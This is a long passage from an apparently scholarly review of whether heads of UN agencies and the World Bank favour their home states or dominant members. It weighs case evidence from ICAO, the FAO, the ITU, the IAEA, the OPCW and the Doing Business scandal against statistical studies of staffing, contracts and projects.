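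The two kinds of post also create different incentives. An FAO head who wants a second term has to please dozens of governments, but a World Bank president mainly needs renomination by the White House, which may have changed hands by then. Banga, whom Biden chose, will finish his first term in mid-2028, while Trump is still in office. If Banga wants a second term, he has good reason to take the Treasury's priorities seriously, whether or not he shares them.

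## What agency heads did for their home states: documents and inquiries

A World Bank president has reasons to please the White House, and a Chinese director-general has reasons to please Beijing. To learn whether agency heads act on these reasons, we need records of what they did in office, such as cables, letters, tribunal judgments and occasionally an official's own account.

Wu Hongbo, the former UN department head who said he would defend China's interests, also described doing so. He told an interviewer that he had instructed UN guards to remove a "Xinjiang separatist" from a seminar, according to *How the U.S. Should Address Rising Chinese Influence at the United Nations* (Schaefer, 2019), a paper for the Heritage Foundation, a conservative American think tank. When an assistant secretary-general complained that this violated freedom of speech, Wu used his higher rank to intimidate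 the official. Wu clearly served his home state, since he admitted it with some pride. But this was far from capture of an agency, because he removed one person from one meeting and ran a department of the UN Secretariat, not an agency.

Beijing can also punish officials who disappoint it. Schaefer notes that in 2018 China arrested Meng Hongwei, the president of the police organization Interpol, and charged him with abuse of power and refusing to "follow party decisions". An American agency head who displeases Washington risks losing the job but not going to prison. If Meng did refuse to follow party decisions, though, his case shows that a Chinese official abroad did not always do what the Party wanted.

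### Taiwan's exclusion from ICAO

The Heritage Foundation (2021) accused Fang Liu of undermining ICAO's neutrality during her six years as secretary general. Its main charges were that ICAO blocked Taiwan's participation and concealed a cyber breach.

Beijing already controlled Taiwan's access to the ICAO Assembly before Liu became secretary general in 2015. The dates seem to support the charge about Taiwan, which attended in 2013 but received no invitation in 2016. But the 2013 invitation came from the president of the Council, who chairs the member states' body, and not from the secretary general, who was then a Frenchman. The Singapore Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *MFA Spokesman's Comments in response to Taiwan's presence at the 38th Session* (2013) welcomed the president's decision to have Taiwan's aviation authority attend as his guest, under the name "Chinese Taipei". ICAO officials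 later said that they had invited Taiwan only because China had asked them to, according to the American broadcaster VOA. The Committee to Protect Journalists' *Taiwanese journalists barred from UN aviation agency assembly* reports that ICAO also turned away every Taiwanese journalist who applied to attend in 2013, then changed its mind after China's request.

In January 2016 Taiwan elected a president from the Democratic Progressive Party, which opposes greater Chinese influence on the island. China did not ask ICAO to invite Taiwan that year. A Chinese foreign ministry spokesman said Taiwan had to accept the one-China policy before it could take part in any international activity (China Daily, *Prerequisite for Taiwan to participate in int'l activity is adherence to one-China*, 2016). Taiwan's government blamed the Council president, Olumuyiwa Benard Aliu of Nigeria, for failing to invite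 it (Kramer, *Taiwan regrets that it has not been invited to the ICAO Assembly*, 2016).

Before the 2019 Assembly, ICAO's spokesman, Anthony Philbin, gave an older reason. He wrote that ICAO recognized Beijing in 1971 as the only legitimate representative of China and had followed the UN's policy ever since, according to Focus Taiwan, a Taiwanese news service. Taiwan's foreign ministry called this a deliberate misinterpretation, saying the resolution did not give Beijing the right to represent Taiwan.

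Taiwan was still outside ICAO four years after Liu left. In September 2025 the US House Foreign Affairs Committee (2025) urged the Council president to invite it. The US transportation secretary, Sean Duffy, also told the Assembly that ICAO should include Taiwan in its technical work (Taipei Times, 2025).

Taiwan's exclusion meets the test about treatment of rivals, since ICAO keeps it out of meetings that other aviation authorities attend. But the documents show China using its influence as a member state before, during and after Liu's tenure. Her nationality may have made the policy easier to carry out, but it can't explain a pattern that began under a French secretary general and continued under a Colombian one. It is also hard to argue that most members oppose the policy, because most governments recognize Beijing. Taiwan's stronger argument is that its absence harms ICAO's safety mandate.

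### ICAO's blocked critics

In January 2020, as the coronavirus spread, several American analysts wrote on Twitter that ICAO should share information with Taiwan. ICAO blocked them, along with congressional staff members and an English teacher in Guangzhou. One analyst posted her criticism on 22 January and found on 25 January that ICAO had blocked her (Axios, *UN aviation agency blocks critics of Taiwan policy on Twitter*, 2020).

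ICAO's explanations were hard to reconcile. It tweeted that it had "not blocked anyone for asking anything about anywhere", according to Free Malaysia Today's *US criticises UN aviation body’s Twitter actions* (2020). But Philbin told Axios that it had blocked "some advocates" who were purposely misrepresenting the organization to promote their own campaigns. Liu's own statement that week was about the outbreak, and in it she said that ICAO's information was online for anyone in the world to read (ICAO (2020)). That access partly addresses the analysts' worry about information, but Taiwan still had no part in the planning.

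The State Department called the blocking "outrageous, unacceptable" (Ortagus (2020), in *ICAO's Outrageous Practice of Blocking Twitter Users Who Reference Taiwan*), and the House Foreign Affairs Committee wrote to complain. Salvatore Sciacchitano, the Italian president of the members' Council, defended the policy as a way to reduce misinformation but conceded that it had caused "some misinterpretation". He asked the secretary general, who headed the secretariat that did the blocking, to review whether the policy matched UN practice (Axios' *In letter to Congress, UN aviation agency justifies Twitter blocks* (2020)).

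This episode looks more like a favour to China than the missing invitation does, because the secretariat acted on its own and against individuals. Axios also found that one of ICAO's social media staff had come from China's aviation authority, though Philbin said she only adapted approved material for Chinese readers. But in March 2019 ICAO had blocked academics and activists who criticized its environmental policies, including a behavioural scientist who had quoted the climate activist Greta Thunberg, and Beijing had no obvious interest in that argument. ICAO's communications office may have blocked critics of every kind, which would explain both episodes. That explanation would be wrong if ICAO had tolerated equally harsh posts from users who supported Beijing's position, but nobody seems to have checked.

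### The hack of 2016

In February 2019 the broadcaster Radio-Canada, citing internal documents, reported that hackers had broken into ICAO's network in November 2016. It said the likely culprits had ties to the Chinese government and that ICAO staff had tried to hide how badly they had handled the attack. ICAO told AFP that the report contained "many erroneous interpretations and conclusions" and greatly exaggerated how serious the malware was. It also said it could not have put aviation at risk because it sets standards and has no operational role.

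The United States accused ICAO of playing down the breach and withheld its dues, demanding wider public access to documents and stronger protection for whistleblowers (Lampert (2019), *U.S. withholds U.N. aviation dues, calls for immediate whistleblower protections*). The Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD), a hawkish Washington think tank, quotes the State Department's claim that ICAO had mishandled allegations of "wrongdoing and retaliation by the Secretary-General". The department also said that the secretariat would not carry out a whistleblower policy the Council had approved. By September 2020 the department had decided to pay, because ICAO had made the main reforms despite resistance from the secretariat and some members (FDD (2021)). The United States therefore got much of what it wanted from an agency with a Chinese head by withholding its dues and working with the Council.

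A later disciplinary case shows why these allegations need careful checking. In December 2021 Liu's successor dismissed James Wan, the deputy director of administration, on five grounds, including that he had obstructed an investigation into a separate cybersecurity incident in 2017. ICAO's memorandum attributed that finding to the UN's investigators, but the ICAO Appeals Board searched their report and couldn't find it (*James Wan v. Secretary General of the International Civil Aviation Organization*, 2022). The investigators had written that Wan approved the internal investigation but delayed telling outsiders until there was conclusive evidence of the source. Two colleagues did testify that he had obstructed the reporting, and an anonymous caller had told one staff member to "drop it".

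The board rejected the obstruction charge but upheld two conflict-of-interest charges. Wan had given his doctoral supervisor a job notice before it was published, then joined the interview panel without telling the other members about the relationship. He had also helped review a project that his supervisor and another of his examiners had worked on. In *James Wan v. Secretary General of the International Civil Aviation Organization* (2024), the United Nations Appeals Tribunal let the dismissal stand.

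The proven misconduct was therefore favouritism towards a supervisor, which did nothing for China. No public inquiry has established that Liu hid the 2016 attack to protect Beijing, and an agency with poor security has its own reasons to hide an attack. The UN's offices in Geneva also kept quiet about a serious hack in 2019, until the news organization The New Humanitarian revealed it in January 2020. The evidence of a favour to China would be much stronger if Liu had promptly reported a similar attack from another country, or had told Beijing more than she told other members.

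### The FAO under Qu Dongyu

Qu began well at the FAO, according to The Diplomat. Member states considered him professionally qualified. He reformed the management, produced a new strategy on climate change and started the Hand-in-Hand Initiative, which combines the FAO's separate databases in one mapping platform. Western governments were willing to work with him, but by 2022 they were complaining about his handling of three matters.

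Their most serious complaint was about the war in Ukraine. According to leaked documents described by The Diplomat, FAO managers blocked an analysis that could have hurt China's plans to buy maize before prices rose. Runde, the American commentator who reported Qu's plan for a longer term, writes in the Jerusalem Strategic Tribune that Qu also refused to criticize Russia's blockade of Ukrainian grain and used the Russian phrase "special military operation". Of all the episodes at Chinese-led agencies, the blocked analysis comes closest to a concrete benefit for the head's home state, because maize buyers pay less while sellers don't expect a shortage.

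Still, the gain was probably small. Maize prices in Chicago had jumped within days of the invasion, so sellers did not need the FAO to warn them. In March 2022 Qu published FAO estimates that the war could raise food and feed prices by 8 to 22 percent, so at most he delayed the bad news by a few weeks. His language on the war matched China's, but many governments in Africa and Asia also avoided condemning Russia, and Qu, who needed their votes in 2023, had reason to do the same.

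Members pushed back in 2022, when Western governments won a Council decision that condemned Russia's aggression and told the FAO to monitor the war's effects on food security closely. China replied that this politicized the agency's work and that the FAO should stay neutral "as a technical platform". The UN Secretary-General had already passed over the FAO that March, when he set up a crisis group and gave the group's food work to the head of the UN's environment programme, which surprised many people. According to The Diplomat, this suggested that other institutions were sidelining the FAO. If so, it fits Johns's model, which predicts that an openly partisan official can no longer persuade anyone and so becomes less useful to a sponsor.

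Western governments also complained about how Qu dealt with the inspectors of the Joint Inspection Unit. Nobody had reviewed the FAO's management for two decades, and in 2019 Qu agreed to a review early the next year. The pandemic delayed it. The inspectors then wanted to concentrate on Qu's own reforms, and he asked them to wait until 2024, after the next election. They suspended the review they had begun and reported the matter to the UN General Assembly. The FAO said a late review could no longer guide the start of Qu's term, as intended. Qu seems to have been protecting his re-election, which many heads might do whatever their nationality. The delay still matters for capture, because members are less likely to detect bias toward a head's home state if they can't get an inspection.

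The last complaint was about staffing and data. Chinese officials held the senior posts dealing with data, and in 2021 an EU delegate asked why a laboratory under the Hand-in-Hand Initiative was monitoring "social unrest" around the world, which the delegate thought exceeded the FAO's mandate. Managers answered that the platform followed UN data rules and rejected more direct oversight by governments. Having several officials from one country in the same field is a reason to look more closely, but these posts are too few to show whether hiring changed after Qu arrived.

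Runde says that Qu later proposed a change to his term that would have kept him in office until 2029. This would have required extending each of his two four-year terms to five years. Runde also says that Qu wanted more control over the World Food Programme, an American-led body with more than twice the FAO's budget. A longer term would have suited Beijing, but it would also have suited Qu, and he needed the members' agreement to get it.

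### Huawei and the Belt and Road Initiative

Critics of the ITU's Houlin Zhao mainly cite his statements. In April 2019, when Washington was urging its allies to keep the Chinese company Huawei out of their mobile networks, Zhao told reporters in Geneva that nobody had produced proof against the company and that blacklisting it without proof was unfair. Lee (2020) went further in *The United Nations*, her testimony to a commission of the US Congress, saying that Beijing was using its leadership of the ITU to promote Huawei as the preferred supplier of 5G equipment.

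Zhao's remarks helped a Chinese company at a useful time, so they count as a mild tilt in official statements. But the ITU does not choose anyone's equipment, and several European governments were also asking Washington for evidence at the time. New IP is a better test of how useful Zhao was to China. Huawei and its Chinese partners brought this proposal to redesign the internet's basic protocols to the ITU while he was in charge. Western governments and internet engineers objected, and the members never adopted it as a standard.

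The agreements on the Belt and Road Initiative are weaker evidence still. China's official list of results from its first Belt and Road Forum, in May 2017, includes a cooperation document with UNIDO, then under Li Yong. The same list includes UNICEF, whose head was American, and WIPO, whose head was Australian. Lee's other examples include a green development coalition launched at the UN Environment Programme and the UN Secretary-General's praise in 2019 for the initiative's "alignment" with the UN's development goals. Secretariats had an obvious reason to sign, because China was offering money for infrastructure and they wanted some for their own programmes. Li may have signed more eagerly than the others, but showing that would require comparing what each agency committed to and spent.

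### Yukiya Amano and the American cables

The best written evidence of an agency head's private promises to a great power concerns Yukiya Amano and the United States. Amano, a Japanese diplomat, was elected in July 2009 to lead the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites and reports to the UN but is not a specialized agency. In late 2010 WikiLeaks and The Guardian published cables from the American mission in Vienna. In one, from October 2009, American diplomats wrote that Amano had told their ambassador he was "solidly in the U.S. court on every key strategic decision", including senior appointments and Iran's alleged weapons programme. He had also warned that he would have to make concessions to developing countries, which expected him to be independent. An earlier cable described the months before he took office as a chance to shape his thinking.

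This was a private assurance about matters on which an agency head should not take sides, and no comparable document has emerged about Liu, Qu, Zhao or Li. But a diplomat writing home has a reason to make a meeting sound successful, and a new head may flatter several governments.

Yukiya Amano's record as head of the IAEA is mixed. In November 2011 the agency published much more detail than it had under his predecessor about Iran's suspected work on a nuclear weapon, and Iran's president accused him of passing on American claims. But the IAEA's board then voted 32 to 2 to express deep concern, with Russia and China in the majority, so he was hardly defying the members. After the United States left the nuclear deal with Iran in 2018, his inspectors kept reporting that Iran was within the deal's main limits, which was inconvenient for Washington. If the United States had controlled the IAEA,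 those reports would probably have been different. He did not obviously do much for Japan, his home country, either. The leaked American cables show the United States courting him, and some willingness on his part.

### The removal of José Bustani

Washington put much more open pressure on José Bustani, a Brazilian diplomat who led the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague. The OPCW's members had reappointed him unanimously in 2000, a year before his first term ended. In early 2002 the United States demanded that he leave, accusing him of financial mismanagement and damaging staff morale. Bustani said the real reason was his effort to bring Iraq into the chemical weapons treaty, which would have sent his inspectors there and complicated the American case for war. He later alleged that John Bolton, then a senior State Department official, had come to his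 office to demand his resignation and mentioned his children.

In March 2002, a motion of no confidence in José Bustani, the OPCW's director-general, failed in its executive council. The United States, which paid 22 percent of the budget, then called a special conference of all members. On 22 April the conference voted to dismiss him by 48 to 7, with 43 abstentions. Abstentions did not count, so the motion easily passed the two-thirds threshold, although only 49 percent of the 98 governments taking part had supported it.

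Bustani appealed to the Administrative Tribunal of the International Labour Organization, which hears staff cases for many agencies. In Judgment 2232 of July 2003, the judges set aside his dismissal. They held that members could not end a head's appointment at will, because that would expose officials to political pressure. They awarded him his lost salary and 50,000 euros in moral damages. By then the invasion of Iraq had happened and an Argentine had led the OPCW for a year.

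The judges did not decide what Washington's motive was, and some members may have agreed that Bustani was a poor manager. Still, this is the clearest case here of a great power overriding an agency's safeguards. It did not involve a head serving his home state, since Bustani's offence was being too independent. The effect on later heads may have mattered more than the dismissal itself, because they all know that it happened and that the judgment came too late to reinstate him.

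### The World Bank's Doing Business scores

Beijing has also influenced the World Bank while an American led it. The Bank's annual *Doing Business* report ranked countries by how easy their rules made it to run a company, and governments cared a great deal about their rankings. In 2020 the Bank found irregularities in the data, and its board later hired the American law firm WilmerHale to investigate.

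WilmerHale published its findings in September 2021, in *Investigation of Data Irregularities in Doing Business 2018 and Doing Business 2020*. The 2017 draft of *Doing Business 2018* ranked China 85th, down from 78th the year before. Chinese officials had repeatedly complained about their ranking, and the World Bank was asking its members, including China, for more capital. WilmerHale concluded that aides to the Bank's president, Jim Yong Kim, had pressured the staff, presumably at his direction, and that Kristalina Georgieva, then the Bank's chief executive, and an adviser had pressed for specific changes to China's data. The staff changed three sets of figures, which returned China to 78th.

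In the Saudi case, staff changed data in the report published in 2019 so that Saudi Arabia replaced Jordan as the most improved country. The investigators linked the change to the same adviser. One possible motive they raised was that Saudi Arabia paid the Bank for advice on improving its ranking. They found no evidence that Georgieva was involved. The correction moved Saudi Arabia's overall rank only from 62nd to 63rd.

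Georgieva, by then head of the IMF, said she disagreed "fundamentally" with the findings about her. Shanta Devarajan, the economist who oversaw the report in 2017, said publicly that she had never pressured him to change data and had asked him to make sure the numbers were right. The economist Joseph Stiglitz called the investigation a hatchet job. On 11 October 2021 the IMF's board said the information before it "did not conclusively demonstrate" that she had played an improper role, and it expressed full confidence in her. European governments had supported her. The US Treasury accepted the decision but said the investigation report raised legitimate concerns.

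The board judged the strength of the proof and did not conclude that the pressure never happened. European governments had also chosen her two years earlier and would have had to find a replacement if she had left. But WilmerHale relied heavily on interviews about conversations from four years earlier, and Devarajan was closer to those conversations than most.

If WilmerHale was right, the officials were trying to keep a large shareholder content while they needed its money. None of them was helping a home state, since Kim was American and Georgieva and her adviser were Bulgarian. China's gain passes the test on published content, but it lasted for one edition, and the Bank stopped the whole publication in September 2021. China got that gain without a Chinese national at the top of the Bank, and probably without having to ask for any particular figure.

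### Which episodes become public

Outsiders know about ICAO's internal quarrels because a staff member leaked documents and a dismissed manager sued, and about Amano's promises because a soldier leaked about 250,000 American diplomatic cables. There has been no comparable leak of Chinese cables, so we can read what American diplomats wrote but have to piece together the Chinese side from its opponents' accusations. Beijing may have received assurances as explicit as Amano's, but we can't assume that it did.

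Accusers also choose what to investigate. Much of the published case against Liu and Zhao comes from American officials, members of Congress and Washington think tanks that want the United States to compete harder with China. Two of the papers came from the same think tank. These critics reported real events, but few examined how non-Chinese heads had handled similar ones. Journalists have also shown far less interest in Liu's Colombian successor or Li's German one.

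This can greatly distort a count of cases. Suppose Chinese and Western heads each did ten favours for their governments, and reporters uncovered six of the Chinese favours and two of the Western ones. The public would wrongly conclude that Chinese heads were three times as partisan. The public also rarely hears when a head refuses a powerful government, because neither side gains from publicising it. Bustani's refusal became known only because Washington forced a vote. If he had resigned when Bolton asked him, there would have been no vote and no judgment, and the OPCW would probably have announced that he was leaving for personal reasons.

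## Who gets jobs and contracts: statistical studies of secretariats

Staff lists and purchasing records cover every agency head, unlike leaks and lawsuits, so they are a better way to apply the tests of hiring and spending. However, they record an official's nationality but not what the official did.

### Which countries hold the senior posts

The Yearbook of the United Nations lists the most senior officials of the UN Secretariat, which does not include the staff of the specialized agencies. Two economists looked up the nationality of everyone listed from 1947 to 2007, about 80 posts a year. They measured overrepresentation by dividing a country's share of these posts by its share of the world's population, so a value of 1 means the two shares are equal.

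Since 1950 Sweden has had on average 0.1 percent of the world's population and 4.3 percent of the posts, so its share of the posts is about 43 times its share of the population. The population figure is heavily rounded and the true ratio could be much lower, but Sweden would still have far more than its proportional share. In a typical year Swedes held three or four of the 80 posts. A proportional share would have given Sweden one post for one year in twelve.

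Sweden looks less extreme by other measures. Based on its 0.8 percent share of world output, its value is about 5. If all of today's members were entitled to equal shares, its value would be about 8. The economists rejected equal shares because a country could then double its entitlement by splitting in two. They also rejected money as a basis, since one dollar, one vote would itself be a product of economic power.

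On the population measure, Finland, Sweden, Norway, New Zealand and Ireland ranked highest. The United States had at least 1.7 times its proportional share, while China had less than a quarter of its share. The Soviet Union was almost never overrepresented either, although a US Senate committee claimed in 1985 that about a quarter of the Soviet officials in the Secretariat were intelligence officers. The claim came from a rival, but it illustrates how a government's control over its nationals can matter as much as their number.

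Whether the five permanent members of the Security Council are overrepresented also depends on the measure. The Global Observatory's *Why Race and Gender Matter in National Monopolies at the UN* (2024) reports that they received more than 20 percent of senior nominations between 1995 and 2022, although they are less than 3 percent of UN member states. But China and the United States alone have more than a fifth of the world's people, so by population the five were not overrepresented as a group. The stronger complaint is that individual countries have long held particular jobs. France has held the peacekeeping department, the United States political affairs, Britain humanitarian affairs and Russia the counter-terrorism office, much as Americans have held the presidency of the World Bank.

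Across countries, the share of UN dues explained 70 percent of the variation in posts, and population only 11 percent. Because dues are almost proportional to national output, the economists could not tell whether the UN was rewarding payment or economic power. When they tracked each country over time, the number of embassies it ran abroad best predicted its posts. A rise of one percentage point in a country's share of the world's embassies went with a rise of 0.6 to 0.7 points in its share of posts, or about half a post. The embassies may not have caused the increase, since a government that wants more influence may open embassies and lobby for posts at the same time.

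Americans held more than 30 percent of the posts in the UN's early years and a far smaller share later, but citizens of other Western countries took most of the posts Americans lost. Western Europe, the United States, Canada, Australia and New Zealand together held 41 percent in 1965 and 45 percent in 2005, while their share of the world's population fell from 18 to 13 percent. To judge whether the American decline hurt the United States, the economists multiplied each country's share of posts by how closely its General Assembly votes matched American votes, on a scale from −1 to 1, and added the results.

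Suppose, using invented numbers, that Americans hold 10 percent of posts, allies with a similarity of 0.5 hold 40 percent, and opponents at −0.4 hold the other half. The index is 0.1 + 0.2 − 0.2, or 0.1. If the allies' similarity drops to 0.1, the index falls to −0.06, although nobody has changed jobs. Similarly, the real index has mostly been below zero since about 1980, but it would hardly have declined if voting patterns had stayed as they were in 1950. A secretariat staffed in proportion to population would have been even less friendly to Washington.

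All this assumes that officials act as their governments vote, although their duty of independence forbids it and staff lists cannot confirm it. Counts of nationality also don't distinguish career diplomats from party loyalists. *Politicizing the Global Bureaucracy* (Arias, Carnegie and Clark, 2026), a preliminary conference paper, found that populist governments of powerful states tend to send less qualified ambassadors to the UN. Ambassadors are not international staff, but a government that prefers loyalists as ambassadors may also prefer them as candidates for other posts.

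### Staff below the top

At lower levels, secretariats have become more representative of the world's population. Parízek and Stephen (2021), in *The Increasing Representativeness of International Organizations' Secretariats*, studied staff in 35 UN bodies from 1997 to 2015. They used panel regression, which follows the same units over several years, to compare three influences on hiring: powerful states' desire for control, the need for effective staff, and pressure to represent the world's people. The need for effective staff mattered throughout the period. The size of a state's population came to matter more, mainly at the expense of powerful states that had been overrepresented.

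The shift was strongest in large, highly visible organizations. The ITU, ICAO and UNIDO are small and technical, so the shift may have been weaker there. The data also end in 2015, the year Houlin Zhao and Fang Liu took office.

In a summary of a related article, Parízek and Stephen report that China's share of UN professional staff stayed at about 1.8 percent throughout those years, while India's rose from 2.1 to 2.7 percent. At the IMF, the number of Chinese staff grew from 43 in 2004 to 99 in 2015, and the number of American professionals fell from 477 to 366, which still left almost four Americans for every Chinese official. China gained its reserved post of deputy managing director in 2011, so we can't tell from the 2004 and 2015 totals whether the post helped increase the number of Chinese staff.

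*China ramps up push for more UN jobs* (Lynch 2025), an article on the development news site Devex, gives more recent figures for the UN Secretariat.

| | China | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the UN's regular budget, 2025 | Just over 20% | 22% |
| Nationals on staff, December 2023 | 137 | 378 |
| Under-secretaries-general, December 2023 | 1 | 2 |
| Assistant secretaries-general, December 2023 | 0 | 5 |
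| Government-funded junior professional officers, 2022–23 | 70 | 26 |
| Interns, 2022–23 | 773 | 532 |

The Secretariat employs about 33,000 people, so the 137 and 378 presumably include only the posts that the UN counts when it judges whether a country is underrepresented. It considers both countries underrepresented. Its yardstick is a "desirable range" for each member, which recent documents base 40 percent on membership, 5 percent on population and 55 percent on dues. With the 2025 dues, the midpoint for China would be roughly:

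0.40 × 0.5% + 0.05 × 18% + 0.55 × 20% ≈ 12%

The American midpoint is between 12 and 13 percent. By this measure, China should have almost as many officials as the United States, but it has little more than a third as many.

Chinese diplomats have asked for more posts, including senior ones, and argued that job cuts caused by the loss of American money should fall most heavily on Americans. The argument rests on the same principle as Romina Bandura's complaint that Americans hold too few posts for what Washington pays. One UN official told Lynch that the Chinese are "not doing much different from what other states do", only more openly.

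In *Staffing the United Nations* (2021), Fung and Lam used several decades of UN data and found significantly more Americans and Europeans than Chinese at every level of staff. Among the permanent members of the Security Council and the countries that hope to join them, only Russia had fewer executive leadership posts than China. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress on China, lists Chinese nationals in top positions in *People's Republic of China (PRC) Representation in International Organizations* (2025). It doesn't list those of other countries, so the list can't show whether China has too many.

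### Do heads hire their compatriots?

Fung and Lam also found that the number of Chinese staff grew faster in agencies with Chinese heads than in others. The base numbers were low, so a few extra people could produce a high growth rate. For example, 5 hires at an agency with 10 Chinese professionals would raise their number by half. Such growth would also have little effect on the UN system as a whole, because the four agencies that Chinese nationals led in early 2020 have only about 6 percent of its 46,585 international professionals. The UN Chief Executives Board's *Personnel Statistics* (2025) list 1,768 at the FAO at the end of 2024, 501 at the ITU, 371 at ICAO and 328 at UNIDO.

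A link between the head's nationality and hiring does not prove that the head favours compatriots. China's dues have risen sharply since 1995, when it paid 0.72 percent of the UN's regular budget. Under the current weights, its midpoint in the Secretariat would have been under 2 percent that year, compared with 12 percent now. An agency that uses a similar formula has good reason to hire more Chinese staff whoever leads it.

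Governments also pay for some junior posts. If a government sends more of these juniors to an agency after its national wins the top post, the victory has led to the hiring, but the new head may have done nothing except accept them. China may also have sought to lead agencies where it was already placing staff.

Fung and Lam's comparison accounts fairly well for China's rising dues, because these should increase Chinese hiring in all agencies, not only in those with a Chinese head. It accounts less well for China's choice of agencies. Fung and Lam describe China's gains as targeted, so the agencies with Chinese heads may also be the ones where Beijing was trying hardest to place people.

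An article in a Cambridge University Press journal tracked the nationality of staff in 25 UN bodies from 1996 to 2022. It tested whether a country's professional staff in an agency grew faster in the year after one of its nationals was head or deputy head. The study controlled for permanent features of each pairing of country and agency, such as the advantages of a founding member, and for changes that affected all countries and agencies in a given year. It also controlled for each country's economic output, working-age population, education, corruption and democracy.

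Holding a top post added about 4 percent a year to a country's professional staff. A country that would otherwise have had 100 professionals would have about 120 after five years. In an agency the size of ICAO, a country with 20 professionals would gain about four over the same period. The effect is clear but small. The five-year figures assume that the gain is the same every year, but in some of the researchers' estimates it shrank after the first year.

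The researchers found no such effect on locally hired support staff. This helps to rule out one innocent explanation, that the agency was simply opening offices in its leader's country, because new offices would also have needed local clerks and drivers. The researchers also found that a country's staff had not been growing unusually fast in the years before it first gained a top post. This makes it less likely that countries simply win the leadership of agencies where their numbers are already rising. It remains possible that a government starts campaigning for the top post and for junior posts at the same time.

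Rising dues remain a problem because only some countries' dues rose, and controlling for national output removes only part of that difference. A stricter test would compare a country's staff in the agency it leads with its staff in other agencies in the same year. Suppose that Chinese staff grow by 5 percent a year across the UN and by 8 percent in agencies with Chinese heads, while other countries' staff grow by 2 percent. The head would appear to add six points if Chinese staff in the Chinese-led agencies were compared with other countries' staff, but only three if they were compared with Chinese staff in other agencies. The main regression does not make the stricter comparison, so its 4 percent estimate may be too high for a country whose dues were rising quickly.

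The average is also weak evidence about any single head. The number of professional staff a country has in one agency typically fluctuates by about 25 percent a year, mostly because many countries have very few, so an effect of 4 percent is hard to see over a four-year term. Even a full list of the FAO's Chinese staff before and after Qu Dongyu's election might not settle whether he favoured compatriots. The researchers also could not separate senior posts from junior ones, and the data leave out consultants, who do much of the UN's work.

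The effect was clear for rich countries before 2010 and weaker afterwards, while for developing countries it became statistically significant only after 2010. The developing countries include China, Brazil and every other country below the World Bank's high-income line, so the result is not about China specifically.

In the preliminary conference paper *Who Are Staffing the UN Organizations*, Huangfu, Li and Wu used official data for 1996 to 2019 and also found that heads tend to select staff from their own countries. This is limited confirmation, because they studied the staffing of the same organizations over largely the same years.

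### Earmarked money as a route to posts

Countries can get their nationals hired through earmarked funding as well as through an agency head's own preference. Earmarked money pays for projects that need staff, and the donor can often nominate some of those staff or send its own people. In the 25 UN bodies studied, countries with a national in a top post gave significantly more voluntary money than others, and larger contributions were followed by more professional staff from the donor country. Some candidates promise such money during their campaigns, which is known as bringing a "dowry".

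If most of the extra hiring happens this way, members could limit it by controlling the money, and agencies that rely on assessed contributions should be harder to influence. The researchers tested this by comparing agencies that got more than 40 percent of their budgets from assessed contributions with the rest. The head's nationality seemed to matter more in the agencies that depended on voluntary money, but the difference was small enough to be due to chance.

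Huangfu and colleagues found that the number of Chinese staff mainly follows China's voluntary contributions, while the number of Americans depends more on who leads the agency. Heads from countries ideologically close to the United States tend to hire more Americans. If this holds up in published work, Washington can gain posts through friendly heads of other nationalities, while Beijing has to pay for them. That would fit the American support for Daren Tang at WIPO, although the finding doesn't show that he hired more Americans.

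In the 25 UN bodies, a country's professional staff also tended to grow when countries that voted like it in the General Assembly held top posts. The pattern was similar when fellow members of its regional organization held them. To test whether heads simply preferred people who spoke their language, the researchers counted only leaders from countries with a different language, and the link remained. Shared training or professional contacts could still explain it.

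In a preliminary conference paper, *Mapping China's Influence at the United Nations*, Lam and Fung (2021) report that countries that vote with China gain more UN leadership posts. But many of these are developing countries, and leaders from upper-middle-income countries were becoming more common anyway. To attribute these gains to China, we would need to see these countries gain more posts than similar countries that vote differently.

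Sponsored junior posts are a slower and more open way to gain influence. A sponsored official serves for a fixed term and then has a better chance of a permanent job. Donor countries first used these posts to place their own nationals, and several governments now also pay for candidates from poorer countries. *Personnel power shift* (Lam and Fung 2024) describes a concerted Chinese effort to prepare candidates for entry-level professional posts, which are hard to win. Careers inside an agency can lead to its top post, as at the ITU, so today's junior officers may be candidates to lead agencies in the 2040s or 2050s.

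An agency might also work less well if many of its officials come from one country. The Cambridge researchers measured how concentrated nationalities were in 14 agencies by squaring each country's share of the staff and adding the squares. The total is 0.10 if ten countries have equal shares, and 0.30 if one country has half the staff and five others have a tenth each. Donor governments gave lower performance ratings to agencies with more concentrated professional staff. The researchers call this only suggestive because they had few observations. The ratings also came from a handful of Western governments, which may have judged agencies partly by how well the agencies got on with them.

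### Contracts

UN organizations also buy goods and services, and a head might steer those purchases to companies at home. The World Bank's records are a poor test of this because borrowing governments, not Bank officials, award most of the contracts. Researchers therefore examined official data on purchases from 2013 to 2018 by 20 UN organizations, where international officials choose the suppliers. They found that companies from donor countries won more contracts than other factors would predict, but companies from countries whose nationals headed an organization had no such advantage.

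The researchers traced the donors' advantage to their nationals on the staff. They used mediation analysis, which estimates how much of the link between two things works through a third. Suppose that a donor gives an extra $10 million and its companies win $1 million more in contracts. If the gain is only $600,000 among donors with the same number of nationals on the staff, then the other $400,000 of the $1 million seems to work through staff. Officials who know a country's companies may tell them about tenders or write requirements that their products meet.

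The weak point in this evidence is that something else may cause the funding, the staffing and the contracts. A country with a large pharmaceutical industry might give money to health agencies, send them pharmacists, and sell them medicines because its medicines are good. The staff would then seem to link the money to the contracts even if they had not influenced any purchase. Randomly assigning staff of different nationalities to purchasing teams would settle the matter, but no agency is likely to do that.

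The finding about heads is useful evidence against one common suspicion, but it is an average over all nationalities. Zhao, Liu and Li Yong were all in office for part of those six years, and an exception among them could disappear in the average. There are also far fewer heads than staff, so the study was much less likely to detect an effect of heads. Still, the bias it did find reached companies through ordinary officials, and a government can have many of those in an agency it has never led.

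## Do agency decisions follow the head or the dominant state? Studies of loans, projects and staff

UN agencies do not seem to buy more from companies in their head's home country, but they could favour that country through other decisions, such as where to run projects, how strict to make loan conditions and how to word reports. Researchers have looked for signs that these decisions favour the head's home state or the dominant member state, which in most of the studies is the United States.

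### Projects at agencies with Chinese heads

In a 2024 conference paper, *China's Leadership of IOs*, Arias and Hulvey collected 12,481 "country-projects" (projects matched to the countries that took part) run by 11 UN agencies between 1988 and 2022. They asked whether, when a Chinese national led the FAO, ICAO, the ITU or UNIDO, countries that vote like China in the General Assembly received more projects and countries that vote like the United States received fewer.

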